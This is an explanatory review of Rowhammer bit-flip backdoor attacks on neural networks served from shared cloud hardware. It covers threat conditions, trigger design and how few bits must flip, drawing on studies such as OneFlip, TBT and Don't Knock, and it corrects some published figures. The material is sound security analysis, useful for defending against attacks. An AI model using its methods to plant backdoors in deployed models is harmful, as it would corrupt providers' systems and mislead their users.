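# Backdoor attacks on neural networks served from shared cloud platforms, and the harm to providers and users

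## How shared model serving works and where a backdoor can enter

A backdoor attack on a neural network is a hidden change that makes the network give an answer the attacker has chosen whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, such as a small coloured square in the corner of a photograph. On inputs without the trigger, the network works as before, so its owner may never suspect anything. Early research dealt mostly with backdoors planted by dishonest trainers. Later work also considers attackers who alter a sound network after its owner has put it into service, while it is in the memory of a rented computer.

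A neural network can be treated as a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values, computes a score for each possible class, and outputs the class with the highest score. Training is the slow search for weights that give correct answers on labelled examples. Inference is running the trained network on new inputs. Both can require expensive hardware, which many companies rent. A cloud service that trains, stores or runs customers' models offers machine learning as a service (MLaaS). Customers whose programs run on the same provider's hardware are called tenants.

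### From upload to answer

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) document *Custom Inference Code with Hosting Services* describes how one MLaaS platform, SageMaker AI, serves a model. The customer starts with a file of trained weights and a container image, which is a package of the software that runs the model. The customer uploads the weights to S3, Amazon's storage service, gives SageMaker their location, and then requests an endpoint, an address to which applications can send requests. SageMaker starts as many machines as the customer specified, copies the weights from S3 into a directory that the container may read but should not write to, and starts the container. The customer's code then loads the weights into memory. When an application sends an input to the endpoint, SageMaker passes it to the container, the network computes an answer, and SageMaker returns the answer.

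By this point there are three copies of the model: one in storage, one in the directory on the serving machine, and one in that machine's memory. The machine uses the copy in memory to answer requests. The read-only setting on the directory stops software in the container from overwriting the copy stored there, but it does not protect the copy in memory from electrical faults in the memory chips.

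SageMaker also sends each container a periodic health check. The container only has to return an empty response with an "OK" status code, though AWS strongly recommends doing more, such as confirming that the model has loaded and running a light test prediction. These checks catch a model that has crashed or run out of memory, but a backdoored model would probably pass them because it predicts correctly on ordinary inputs. The platform starts new containers when the customer creates or updates an endpoint, when it applies security patches and when it replaces unhealthy machines. Between those events, the loaded weights can stay in memory for a long time. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) describes the same arrangement in general terms, with weights that are loaded into memory on a shared host and remain constant in normal operation.

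### What the tenants share

SageMaker runs on rented machines. Machines rented from AWS are usually virtual ones, called EC2 "instances", and several can run on one physical computer. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances*, EC2 instances share hardware by default, so several customers' accounts may occupy the same physical computer. A customer can pay for hardware that no other account uses, but any attached volume of EBS, Amazon's disk storage, stays on shared equipment.

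AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes how customers on the same machine share only some of its parts. Most instance types have their own processor cores for as long as they run. On the cheaper "burstable" types, two customers may take turns on one core, and the system clears the first customer's leftover data before the second begins. Some instance sizes share part of the outermost processor cache. Two instances never share a memory page, the small block in which a computer allocates memory, at the same time.

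That last rule does not fully solve the problem. AWS wrote it to address side channels, where one tenant infers another's secrets from timing or similar clues. Rowhammer, the memory fault behind the attacks discussed here, does not need a shared page, since pages with different owners can still be adjacent on a memory chip. According to *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021), the only requirement is a vulnerable chip that holds both the attacker's data and the victim's.

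Graphics processors (GPUs), which run many neural networks, are expensive, and they sit idle while a model waits for requests. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* lists reducing unused capacity as a purpose of sharing them. In time-slicing, the simplest method, several workloads take short turns on one GPU. Red Hat's *About GPU time slicing* notes that the workloads share GPU memory without strict isolation, and NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* confirms that the method provides neither memory isolation nor fault isolation. NVIDIA's alternative, Multi-Instance GPU, provides both by dividing the chip into partitions. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* still recommends time-slicing for workloads that use little of the GPU, such as inference services that idle between requests.

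Sharing hardware is a threat only where someone untrusted can run a program on it. These guides concern Kubernetes, software that manages containers across a pool of machines, and the pool's administrator might admit only teams from a single company. Similarly, some SageMaker endpoints hold several models, which share the endpoint's processors and accelerators, according to AWS's *Deploy models for real-time inference*. One customer might own all of those models.

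*AroMa* (Chen, Merugu and colleagues, 2023), a study of attacks on shared deep-learning hardware, distinguishes sharing in space, where tenants use different parts of a device at the same time, from sharing in time, where they use the same part one after another. Rowhammer requires sharing in space, since the attacker's data and the victim's must be in the memory chip together. A time-sliced GPU involves both kinds, because tenants take turns using the computing units while the memory can hold everyone's data throughout.

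Containers on the same machine usually share an operating-system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel or the container software could let one tenant reach another's files or memory through software alone. For some of its container services, AWS uses Firecracker, which runs workloads in small virtual machines that share much less software. These virtual machines can still share physical memory.

### What counts as a backdoor

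Two conditions define a backdoor, and a model must meet both. Write f(x, θ) for the class that a network with weights θ assigns to an input x. Let y be the correct class, Δ the trigger, t the attacker's chosen class and θ′ the altered weights. In essentials following Tol and colleagues, the model has a backdoor if

- f(x, θ′) = y: on clean inputs the answer is still right;
- f(x + Δ, θ′) = t: on inputs with the trigger the answer is the attacker's.

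No real model is right on every input, so researchers measure how often each condition holds. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into ten classes, one of which is "bird", and a tester has 1,000 photographs, 100 from each class. Before the attack, the classifier labels 920 correctly, a clean accuracy of 92%. After the attack, it labels 912 correctly, or 91.2%. The tester then adds the trigger to the 900 photographs that do not show birds, and the altered model labels 855 of them "bird". The attack success rate is 855/900, or 95%.

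Attack success rate and clean accuracy need to be read together. A damaged model that labels every picture "bird" has an attack success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy is 10% and its owner will soon notice. An untouched model keeps its clean accuracy of 92% and might label nine of the 900 triggered pictures as birds, an attack success rate of 1%. If the tester had also counted the 100 real birds, the untouched model would have scored around 10% without any attack, so the way a study counts can matter when rates are low. An attack success rate of 95% describes a model whose weights the attacker has already changed, so it does not measure the chance that an attacker will manage to change them.

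The second condition separates backdoors from plain sabotage, which bit flips can also cause. Hong and colleagues studied flips that ruin a network's overall accuracy, and *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) used flips to reduce networks' accuracy to the level of random guessing. Both attacks hurt every user at once, which makes them harder to overlook than a backdoor.

### Three points of entry

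An attacker can plant a backdoor during training, in the stored model file, or in the copy that is running in memory.

The concern that a backdoor can enter during training goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Training a large network then took weeks on many processors, and customers had begun to hand the job to cloud services. As a sign of how many researchers were renting, Gu and colleagues note that the price of one Amazon machine with 16 GPUs reached $144 an hour, the maximum possible, two days before a large conference's 2017 deadline. In their scenario, the customer sends the trainer a description of the network and gets weights back. She does not fully trust the trainer, so she keeps some labelled examples to herself (a validation set) and accepts the model only if its accuracy on them reaches a threshold she has set.

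A backdoored model can pass that test because the validation set holds ordinary inputs, which the model classifies correctly. The trainer does not need to see the set. Gu and colleagues explain why such a model should be possible by imagining two networks, one that classifies the image and one that detects only the trigger, with a final step that lets the second override the first. The customer has fixed the model's structure, so the trainer cannot add a second network and must find weights that make a single network do both jobs. Gu and colleagues found such weights by poisoning the training data, that is, by adding examples that carried the trigger and a false label. They demonstrated this first on handwritten digits with a small mark in the corner of the image, and later on traffic signs.

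The second point of entry is the model file. Many developers download a trained network from a public repository and retrain part of it for their own purpose, which is called transfer learning. Gu and colleagues showed that a backdoor in the downloaded network can survive the retraining. An attacker might also tamper with a good file in storage or on its way to the customer. The customer can detect such tampering fairly easily with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. The hash reveals any change made after the customer recorded it, but not a backdoor that was already there.

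The third place a backdoor can enter is the loaded copy of the model. The attacker changes its weights after the customer has inspected the training data, tested the model and perhaps scanned it for backdoors. Those checks correctly found no backdoor, because the model was still clean. The attack leaves the stored file unchanged, so its hash will match.

Researchers disagree about how much evidence this leaves. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *ROBBIN*, a recent attack study, that such attacks leave no forensic artifacts. Tol and colleagues write more carefully that once the program leaves memory, no trace remains "except misclassified outputs". Their account is better because a customer who logs inputs and answers may hold evidence of the attack, though she would have to know what to look for. A check on the weights while the model is running could also expose the attack.

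A backdoor added to a model already in memory lasts only until the platform unloads that model. At the next update or security patch, SageMaker starts a new container from the clean file, and the attacker has to begin again, perhaps on a different machine. An endpoint may also run on several machines, each with its own copy of the weights. If the attacker alters only one copy, a triggered input works only if the platform happens to send it there. A backdoor inserted during training avoids both problems because every copy loaded from the model file contains it.

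The entry points can overlap. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* that if an attacker flips a bit in memory during the last stage of training, the change could be saved permanently in the model file.

### How a program can change memory it does not own

A computer's main memory, DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and the capacitors are arranged in rows. Because the charge leaks, the memory must refresh every row before the data is lost, generally once every 64 milliseconds in DDR3 and DDR4.

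Each time a program reads from a row, the chip switches the voltage on that row's control wire. If the cells are packed closely enough, the switching disturbs the neighboring rows and makes their capacitors leak charge a little faster. One read does no harm, but if a program rapidly reads the same rows over and over, a weak cell nearby may lose so much charge before its next refresh that the chip reads its bit as the opposite value. This effect, called Rowhammer, gets around the rules against writing to anyone else's memory because the program accesses only its own.

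The weak cells are few, and their locations vary from chip to chip because of manufacturing differences. Roy and colleagues stress that even chips of the same model from the same maker can differ greatly. An attacker therefore cannot flip just any bit.

Flipping one bit of a weight can change its value slightly or enormously, depending on the bit's position. In a full-precision model, each weight is a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, some for the scale and the rest for the fine detail. In an example from Li and colleagues, a single flip can turn a weight of 0.75 into 0.875, 1.5, −0.75 or about 2.5 × 10³⁸. A quantised model stores its weights in fewer bits, often as 8-bit integers, and a single flip can do much less damage.

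Memory makers use two main protections against Rowhammer. Target row refresh detects rows that programs open unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early, but researchers have found access patterns that get around it. Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that let it correct or detect a small number of flips. This makes the attack harder, although Tol and colleagues cite work that bypassed ECC too.

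ECC memory is normal in servers but uncommon in most consumer-grade systems, as Li and colleagues observe. An attack that works on a desktop computer without ECC may therefore not work in a data centre.

### Four conditions for the attack

Li and colleagues call their own attack OneFlip, because it plants a backdoor by changing a single bit. It depends on four conditions:

1. Co-location: the attacker's program runs on the same physical machine as the victim's model.
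2. Vulnerable memory: the machine's memory has cells that Rowhammer can flip, including one that can be made to hold the bit the attacker wants to change.
3. White-box knowledge: the attacker knows the model's structure and weights, and has a small set of ordinary inputs to work with.
4. Access to the input: the attacker can get an input with the trigger to the model after the change.

The attacker needs all four conditions to hold on the same machine while the same copy of the model stays loaded. Evidence for one condition does not establish another, and most attack studies assume at least one of them outright.

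Researchers usually assume co-location, starting with the attacker's and victim's programs already on one computer. Studies also differ in how closely they place the two programs. Yao and colleagues let the attacker's program map the victim's weight file into its own memory for reading. This is plausible for two programs under one operating system, but it does not fit two separate EC2 instances, because AWS's rule is that instances never share memory pages.

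To exploit weak memory cells, an attacker has to find them, and the model has to end up on the chip that the attacker examined. Roy and colleagues therefore assume repeated deployments on a fixed platform, so that one survey of the memory can be used for many attacks. They consider their method most relevant to services that run for a long time. Their assumption would be less likely to hold if a provider often moved its customers between machines.

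Yao and colleagues give two reasons why an attacker might have white-box knowledge of a model. Training is expensive, so many services use public models whose weights anyone can download, and attackers may be able to extract private weights through information leaks. The first reason is sound but limited, because developers who adapt a public model often replace and retrain its last layers, and OneFlip changes a weight in the very last one. An attacker who has only the public version would then lack the retrained weights in that layer. Chen and colleagues add that the attacker must learn how the weights are laid out in memory, which could take prohibitively long in a cloud. They expect such attacks to be easier on small devices outside the data centre, which tend to have weaker protection.

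An attacker's access to the input depends on the application. Anyone with an account can send a picture to a public image-labelling service. If the pictures come from a hospital scanner or a camera on a car, the attacker has to break into the data stream or put the trigger in front of the lens. Renting a virtual machine on the same hardware as the model does not help with either.

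## Simulations of how few bits must change

Because cells that Rowhammer can flip are rare, each additional bit makes a backdoor harder to plant. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker could flip any chosen bit nine times out of ten, and that the flips were independent. A backdoor needing 12 chosen bits would then work 28% of the time, and one needing 84 would work about once in 7,000 attempts. Researchers therefore had a strong reason to reduce the number of bits a backdoor needs.

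Most of this work is simulation. A researcher loads a model, uses ordinary software to overwrite chosen bits in a copy of its weights, and measures how the altered copy classifies test images. The simulation doesn't involve Rowhammer or a second tenant. It is a fair way to find out what a set of bit flips would do to a model if they happened.

### One flip can ruin a model

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong and colleagues simulated a co-located attacker on an MLaaS platform and measured lost accuracy rather than backdoors. In earlier work on random errors, which they cite, Qin and co-workers corrupted 2,600 of the 2.5 million weights in a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and the network lost no more than 5% of its accuracy. Hong and colleagues wanted to know how much damage the worst possible bit flip would do.

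Researchers tested 19 image classifiers, from small networks that read handwritten digits to large ones for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the eight digit networks, they flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time, and retested the model after each flip. Doing the same for VGG16, which has 138 million weights, would have taken about 942 days, so for the ImageNet models they sampled 20,000 weights and flipped only the bit most likely to do damage in each.

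Hong and colleagues counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping a single bit in it could make the model lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. In nearly all the models, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. All 19 models had at least one weight in which a single flip could remove over 90% of the model's accuracy.

The damaging flips make a weight so large that its effect overwhelms everything else the network computes. In the five models where Hong and colleagues compared the two directions, every damaging flip turned a 0 into a 1. Flipping a 1 to a 0 can only reduce the weight's magnitude, which does little harm to the network.

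For the cloud scenario, they combined these results with published data on which cells flip in 12 real memory chips. An attacker who could choose where the flip landed needed a median of 64 hammering attempts (range 4 to 4,679). They estimated that an attacker who could not choose the location had at least a 1.3% chance of doing serious damage with a random flip in VGG16's weights.

Far fewer weights would serve for a backdoor, which has to leave ordinary inputs alone.

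In a side experiment, Hong and colleagues came closer to a backdoor by looking for single bit flips that would make a network misread one chosen image while lowering its overall accuracy by less than 5%. In one digit-recognition network, they found 141 weights where such a flip could make the network read a particular 4 as a 6. This still falls short of a backdoor because it has no trigger. The attacker must choose the image in advance and cannot transfer the effect to another one. According to Li and colleagues, *One-Bit Flip Is All You Need*, a later attack on quantised models, has the same limit. It also requires the attacker to take part in training, in order to release a model that one flip can compromise.

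### The aim that backdoor attacks share

A single formula can combine the two conditions that define a backdoor. Let ℓ(x, c; θ) be a penalty that grows as a network with weights θ gives class c a lower score on input x. With y, t, Δ and θ′ as before, the attacker looks for the θ′ and Δ that minimise

average over x of [ ℓ(x, y; θ′) + λ · ℓ(x + Δ, t; θ′) ],

where θ′ may differ from the original θ in at most k bits.

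The first term keeps errors on clean inputs low, and the second pushes triggered inputs into the chosen class. The attacker sets the relative weight of the two with λ. If k is very large, the problem amounts to retraining the model with poisoned data, which Gu and colleagues had already shown to work. The problem gets harder as k shrinks, because the attacker has fewer ways to redirect triggered inputs without raising errors on clean ones.

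### From hundreds of flips to about ten

In *TBT*, Rakin, He and Fan (2020) attacked ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Flipping 84 of the model's 88 million weight bits made it assign 92% of test images containing the trigger to the chosen class. Like most later methods, theirs targets the end of the network. It ranks the neurons that feed the final layer by their influence on the chosen class, then alters weights attached to the most influential ones.

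The results vary a lot by target class. An earlier version of the paper, *TBT* (2019), reports them for each of the ten possible target classes, using a trigger that covers just under 10% of the image. The attack success rate ranged from 81% to 99%, and clean accuracy after the attack ranged from 81% to 92%. The same class scored lowest on both measures. An owner with even a small set of test images would probably notice the drop in accuracy for that class, but the drop was far smaller for the best target classes.

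A year later, Chen et al. (2021), in *ProFlip*, reported a success rate above 94% on the same model and dataset with 12 flips. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 took 15. Chen et al. claim that ProFlip needs 28 to 34 times fewer flips than the best earlier attack at an equal success rate. If so, the earlier attack would have needed roughly 340 to 410 flips to match ProFlip. This is compatible with the sevenfold drop from TBT's 84 flips to 12, since TBT reached a success rate of only 92%, and gaining the last few points can take many more flips.

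In their survey of earlier attacks, Roy and colleagues give the counts of 84 and 12 for a smaller network, ResNet-20, which appears to be a mistake. Both original abstracts name ResNet-18, and 88 million bits is far too many for ResNet-20, since the version Tol and colleagues attacked has only 2.2 million. The downward trend is the same either way, but the search covered many more bits than it would have in ResNet-20.

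Some new attacks did not lower the number of bit flips needed. Li and colleagues put TrojViT and Deep-TROJ at around a hundred flips each. TrojViT extended the method to vision transformers, networks that treat an image as a sequence of patches. Deep-TROJ (2024) flips bits in the record of where a block of weights is stored in memory, rather than in the weights, so that the model reads a different block. HPT needs around ten flips, and its designers worked mainly on making the trigger harder to see.

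In *Tossing in the Dark*, Wang, Tang and colleagues present an attack on "gray-box" models, where the attacker has only partial knowledge of the target. Needing less knowledge could matter more in practice than flipping a few fewer bits, since many companies keep their weights private, but the attack still has to flip a set of bits.

### How OneFlip gets by with one

In OneFlip, a 2025 attack, Li and colleagues first choose a bit whose flip would be useful and then design a trigger for it. Many earlier methods started with a trigger and searched for bits to suit it.

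The attack takes place in the network's last layer, which turns a list of features into a score for each class. Each feature is the output of one neuron in the layer before. The last layer multiplies each feature by a separate weight for every class, and a class's score is essentially the sum of the products for that class. A neuron with output a, connected to the attacker's class by weight w, therefore contributes w × a to that class's score.

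An attacker can get a large contribution by increasing either the weight w or the neuron's output a. Increasing w seems better because it affects only one class, but most trained weights lie between −1 and 1, and a single flip cannot raise one of them to a value such as 10. Flipping the highest bit of the scale produces a value near 10³⁸, which wrecks the model, and flipping any other bit leaves the weight below 2. OneFlip therefore uses a weight between 1 and 2 and relies on the trigger to make the neuron's output large.

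In Li and colleagues' illustration, the flip turns a weight of 0.75 into 1.5, and the trigger raises the neuron's output from 0.1 to 10. There are four cases to compare:

| Input | Weight | Neuron's output | Contribution to the chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, before the flip | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Clean, after the flip | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Triggered, before the flip | 0.75 | 10 | 7.5 |
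| Triggered, after the flip | 1.5 | 10 | 15 |

The bit flip adds 0.075 to the score for the attacker's class on a clean image, which is too little to change most answers. When the trigger is present, it adds 15, which is usually enough to make that class the model's answer.

In the third row, the trigger multiplies the contribution by 100 and the flip only doubles it, so the trigger alone produces 7.5 on an unmodified model. If 7.5 were enough, the attacker would not need Rowhammer.

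Before the flip, the attacker's class gets 7.5, which is often not enough because the same neuron feeds every class. If the neuron's weight to another class is 0.8, the trigger gives that class 8 and the attack fails. After the flip, the attacker's class gets 15 and wins. The attack depends on the chosen weight being clearly larger than the neuron's other weights, and a weight above 1 usually is.

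The illustration also understates how strong the flip can be. In the materials Li and colleagues released for checking their results, one weight goes from about 0.107 to 1.707, a sixteenfold increase. With a neuron output of 10, its contribution would rise from about 1.1 to 17. In that example, the model's accuracy on clean images falls from 86.43% to 86.40%, and the model assigns every triggered test image to the chosen class.

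### Measured results, with and without the flip

Li and colleagues ran the control required in the third row by testing the trigger on unaltered models and, separately, the altered models on images without the trigger. The table shows both results beside those of the full attack. GTSRB is a set of German traffic sign images in 43 classes, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The last column covers a different kind of attack that leaves the model unaltered.

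| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy before | Accuracy lost (points) | Trigger only | Flip only | Trigger and flip | Best pattern without a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 14.26% | 10.24% | 99.96% | 44.15% |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 4.57% | 3.27% | 99.35% | 28.54% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 1.36% | 1.27% | 99.93% | 34.38% |
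| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 81.07% | 0.003 | 0.65% | 0.11% | 99.33% | 56.28% |

The full attack averages a 99.6% success rate and a 0.06-point loss of accuracy. Success rates were between 99.84% and 99.98% on four other combinations of dataset and model, so the result does not depend on a single network or dataset.

The trigger alone has very little effect. The "flip only" figures suggest that Li and colleagues included images of the chosen class when calculating success rates. Including them barely changes rates above 99%, but the 14.26% on CIFAR-10 is then only about four points above the natural rate of 10%.

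"Trigger only" is still a rather weak control. Li and colleagues designed that trigger to excite one neuron, expecting the neuron's weight to change. An attacker with no access to the memory would design something else. The last column shows results for one alternative, a targeted universal perturbation, which is a single pattern optimised to push any image into a chosen class on the unaltered model. It succeeded on 29% to 56% of images.

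Li and colleagues describe these rates as very low, which seems too dismissive of a method that sends more than half of all ImageNet pictures to one class out of 1,000 and needs neither co-location nor vulnerable memory. The flip is more fairly credited with raising the rate from between 29% and 56% to over 99%. That increase would matter a great deal to an attacker who gets only one chance, but much less to one who can keep sending new images until one works.

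The averages also cover only selected bits. Li and colleagues gave the attacker 1,024 clean images, discarded any weight whose flip lowered accuracy on those images by more than 0.1 points, and kept only the pairs of weight and trigger that succeeded on every image. This procedure is reasonable because a real attacker would select bits the same way. But the 99.6% figure is for the best bits in the model, and an attacker on a real machine may not be able to flip any of them.

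In the CIFAR-10 model, 789 of the 5,120 weights in the last layer are candidates because they have a bit of the right kind, including at least 69 for each class. In the ImageNet model, every class has at least 30 candidates out of 768 weights. These counts were taken before the selection, so fewer weights are usable.

Preparing the attack took about 24 minutes for CIFAR-10 and three days for ImageNet on a machine with an NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPU. An attacker can do this elsewhere before attacking the victim's machine, provided the owner does not replace the weights in the meantime. Li and colleagues also tested OneFlip against several defences, including retraining.

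### One flip in a quantised model

ProFlip's 12 flips and OneFlip's single flip are not directly comparable, because ProFlip attacks quantised models and OneFlip attacks full-precision ones. Li and colleagues showed how much the format matters by adapting TBT to 32-bit weights, where it needed more than 2,000 flips on each of the four datasets. TBT calculates new values for a group of weights and then flips every bit that differs between the old and new values, and even a small change to a 32-bit number can alter many of its bits.

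Quantised models had seemed harder to attack with a single bit flip. An 8-bit weight is stored as a whole number from −128 to 127 and multiplied by a fixed scale factor, so one flip can change that number by at most 128. When Hong and colleagues stored the weights of their digit-recognition networks in fewer bits, the share of vulnerable weights fell from about 50% to 1–2%.

OneFlip had already shown, however, that a backdoor needs only a weight that stands out from its neighbours, not an enormous one. The range of an 8-bit number is wide enough for that. For instance, a weight stored as 10 becomes 74 if the bit worth 64 flips from 0 to 1.

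Li, Luo and Zeng presented SoleFlip, an attack on quantised models that also changes a single bit, in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025). They tested it on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and included a vision transformer among the models. The average attack success rate was 98.9%, and the average loss of clean accuracy rounded to 0.0%. SoleFlip is best compared with ProFlip, because both attack quantised models and were tested on the same datasets. In the four years between them, the number of flips fell from about a dozen to one.

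### From a simulated flip to a real one

A simulation overwrites a bit in a copy of the weights, so the change always works and affects nothing else. It therefore cannot show that an attacker could flip that bit on a given machine. According to Roy and colleagues, earlier designs assumed that the attacker could flip any bit at any location. Tol and colleagues found simulated attacks "often unrealistic in practice" because of hardware limits.

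On real hardware, hammering can miss its target or flip bits that the attacker wanted to leave alone. Yao and colleagues warn that either error may spoil an attack that depends on a chain of flips. A one-flip attack is much less vulnerable to misses because it needs to flip only one bit from a list of candidates, but unwanted flips can still ruin the model.

Li and colleagues tested OneFlip on real memory in two desktop computers, one with Samsung DDR3 and the other with Hynix DDR4. They found 22,918 cells that Rowhammer could flip, about half of them from 0 to 1, the direction OneFlip needs. The same cells remained vulnerable after a restart. They report that the attack worked on both types of memory.

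Li and colleagues do not report how many attempts they needed or how often the intended bit flipped. The 99.6% figure measures only what the model does after the bit has changed. The materials they released for others to check cover only the preparation of the attack, which was simulated. They consider the practical risk low because white-box knowledge and co-location can be hard to obtain.

The supplement to the SoleFlip paper, *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, also describes a test on two machines. It reports the same total of 22,918 flippable cells, with the same split between the two directions. Two separate surveys of memory would be very unlikely to produce identical counts, and the two papers share three authors. Both attacks almost certainly rely on a single survey of the same two computers, so SoleFlip adds little hardware evidence of its own.

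## Experiments on real computer memory

In *Don't Knock*, first posted in 2021, four years before OneFlip, Tol and colleagues studied how much of a simulated backdoor could be reproduced on a real chip. They hammered computer memory, recorded which cells flipped, and asked whether an attacker limited to those cells could still plant a backdoor.

The attacker's main difficulty is finding weak cells in the right places. A computer divides its memory into pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, and a model's weights fill several of them. The attacker cannot move a weak cell, but can sometimes influence which physical page the operating system gives to the victim. Each bit the attacker wants to change needs a physical page with a weak cell at exactly the same position within the page, and that cell must flip in the right direction.

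### The odds of finding a usable page

Tol and colleagues surveyed a 128 MB buffer of DDR3 memory, which took 94 minutes. The buffer holds 32,768 pages, and each page happens to hold 32,768 bits. Write n for the average number of usable weak cells in a page, S for the number of bits in a page and N for the number of pages. If the weak cells are spread evenly, one given position is weak with probability n/S, and two given positions are both weak with probability of about n(n − 1)/S². If q is the probability that a single page fits, the chance that at least one page in the buffer fits is

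1 − (1 − q)^N.

Tol and colleagues set n to 34. If the attacker needs to flip one bit in a page, q is about 1 in 964, so the buffer should contain about 34 suitable pages and the attacker is almost sure to find one. For two bits in the same page, q drops to about 1 in 957,000 and the chance of success to about 3%. For three bits, the chance is 0.003%. They concluded that an attacker can realistically flip only one chosen bit in each page.

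The value of 34 looks wrong. Tol and colleagues counted 381,962 flips in the whole buffer, or 11.7 per page, and 34 seems to be the count for a single page that they used as an illustration. Their simplified formula also counts cells that flip in either direction, although a stored 0 needs a cell that flips from 0 to 1. They found the two directions about equally common, so only half the cells are of use for any particular bit. Both corrections lower the odds:

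| Usable weak cells per page | One required bit | Two required bits on one page |
|---|---|---|
| 34 (as published) | almost 100% | 3.4% |
| 17 (right direction only) | almost 100% | 0.8% |
| 11.7 (from the buffer's total) | almost 100% | 0.4% |
| 5.8 (from the total, right direction only) | 99.7% | 0.09% |

The corrected figures strengthen the case against attacks that need two bits on a page. They also make one-bit attacks a little less certain to work, because the chance of failure grows with the number of bits needed. If each bit has a 99.7% chance of a match, an attacker would find every match about 97% of the time for a backdoor that needs ten bits on ten pages, and about three-quarters of the time for one that needs 99 bits. The attacker can improve these odds by surveying more memory, but at the speed Tol and colleagues report, surveying 16 GB would take more than eight days. They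 also found that surveying one large buffer made the system unresponsive.

Differences between chips matter more than either correction. Tol and colleagues calculated averages of 1.05 to 28.77 flips per page for 14 DDR3 chips in an earlier published survey, and nine of those chips averaged about two or fewer. The six DDR4 chips they surveyed themselves averaged 2.04 to 109.48. On the least vulnerable DDR3 chip, a 128 MB buffer would have only about a 41% chance of containing a match for one required bit. Even on the most vulnerable DDR4 chip, the chance of a match for two required bits on one page would be about 9%.

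### Ten flips on ten pages

TBT, the earlier attack that changes weights in a network's last layer, breaks the rule of one bit per page. When Tol and colleagues applied it to ResNet-20, a small image classifier, it required 44 bit flips, all on the single memory page that holds the network's last layer.

Their own method spreads the changes over the whole network. It divides the model's pages into as many groups as there are flips to make and picks the weight in each group whose change would most help the backdoor. It then retrains only those weights while adjusting the trigger. Retraining tends to alter several bits of a weight at once, so the method periodically keeps the highest altered bit and restores the others. In their four-bit example, retraining moves a weight from 1101 to 1010 (from 13 to 10), which would take three flips. Keeping only the highest altered bit gives 1001, or 9,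 which is close to the intended value and takes one flip. The error jumps each time the method restores bits, and further retraining brings it down again.

Tol and colleagues compared what each method planned with what their surveyed memory could supply. These are the results for an 8-bit ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Planned flips | Planned attack success | Flips the memory could supply | Attack success with those flips |
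|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining all weights on poisoned data | 172,891 | 99.98% | 33 | 2.63% |
| Retraining the last layer only | 2,238 | 97.10% | 1 | 2.90% |
| TBT | 44 | 95.43% | 1 | 4.71% |
| Their method, several bits per weight | 22 | 99.55% | 5 | 14.40% |
| Their method, one bit per weight | 10 | 94.62% | 10 | 92.67% |

The last two rows show that the attack depends heavily on changing at most one bit per weight. Without that limit, the planned backdoor was better, but the attack produced almost no backdoor in real memory.

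TBT did badly because its 44 bit flips work as a set. When Tol and colleagues kept only the most influential flip and restored the other 43 bits, very little of the backdoor remained. This result counts against TBT's plan but does not rule out last-layer attacks in general, because OneFlip later needed to flip only one bit in that layer, although in a full-precision model.

The ten-flip backdoor, limited to flips possible in real memory, lowered ResNet-20's clean accuracy from 91.78% to 89.04%, whereas the plan would have lowered it only to 91.24%. Larger networks also needed many more flips. ResNet-50, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, needed 1,475. The attack success rate was 96.20%, but clean accuracy fell from 76.13% to 68.94%, which would give a provider good reason to investigate.

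### Hammered results and calculated ones

Most of the results on the right-hand side of that table are calculations rather than records of attacks on hardware. For the rival methods, Tol and colleagues checked each planned flip against their map of weak cells, discarded those that matched no weak cell, and tested the rest. TBT's 4.71% is therefore based on real memory, which makes it more realistic than a simulation in which every bit can flip, but it does not come from hammering TBT's flips into a loaded model.

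Tol and colleagues used Rowhammer to insert their own backdoor into a model held in a desktop computer's DDR4 memory. It is unclear which model they used, since it is ResNet-20 in the abstract but ResNet-18 in the description of the experiment. The abstract also gives a clean accuracy of 89% and an attack success rate of 92%, while the list of contributions gives 91% and 94% for what should be the same attack. The higher figures match the planned results, so the lower ones are safer to quote.

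The estimated length of an attack is the number of flips multiplied by 0.4 seconds, the time it takes to hammer one row. That gives four seconds for ten flips and about ten minutes for 1,475, excluding the survey and getting the model's pages into place.

Tol and colleagues report a "match rate" of 99.99%, but this is a poor measure of collateral damage. It combines the share of required flips that the memory can supply with a small penalty for accidental flips. The penalty is the number of accidental flips in a page divided by 32,768, so the four per page that they typically saw hardly affect the match rate, and even 300 would leave it at 99%. They did find that accidental flips had a very limited effect on their 8-bit models.

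Yao and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that an attacker could flip a planned set of bits in a loaded model. Their attack, DeepHammer, destroys a network's accuracy rather than planting a backdoor, but it faces the same matching problem, so its search considers only bits that the surveyed memory can flip. Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, the search found sets of 2 to 24 flips that would reduce the network to random guessing. Flipping 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-20 lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the damage depended on which bits were flipped.

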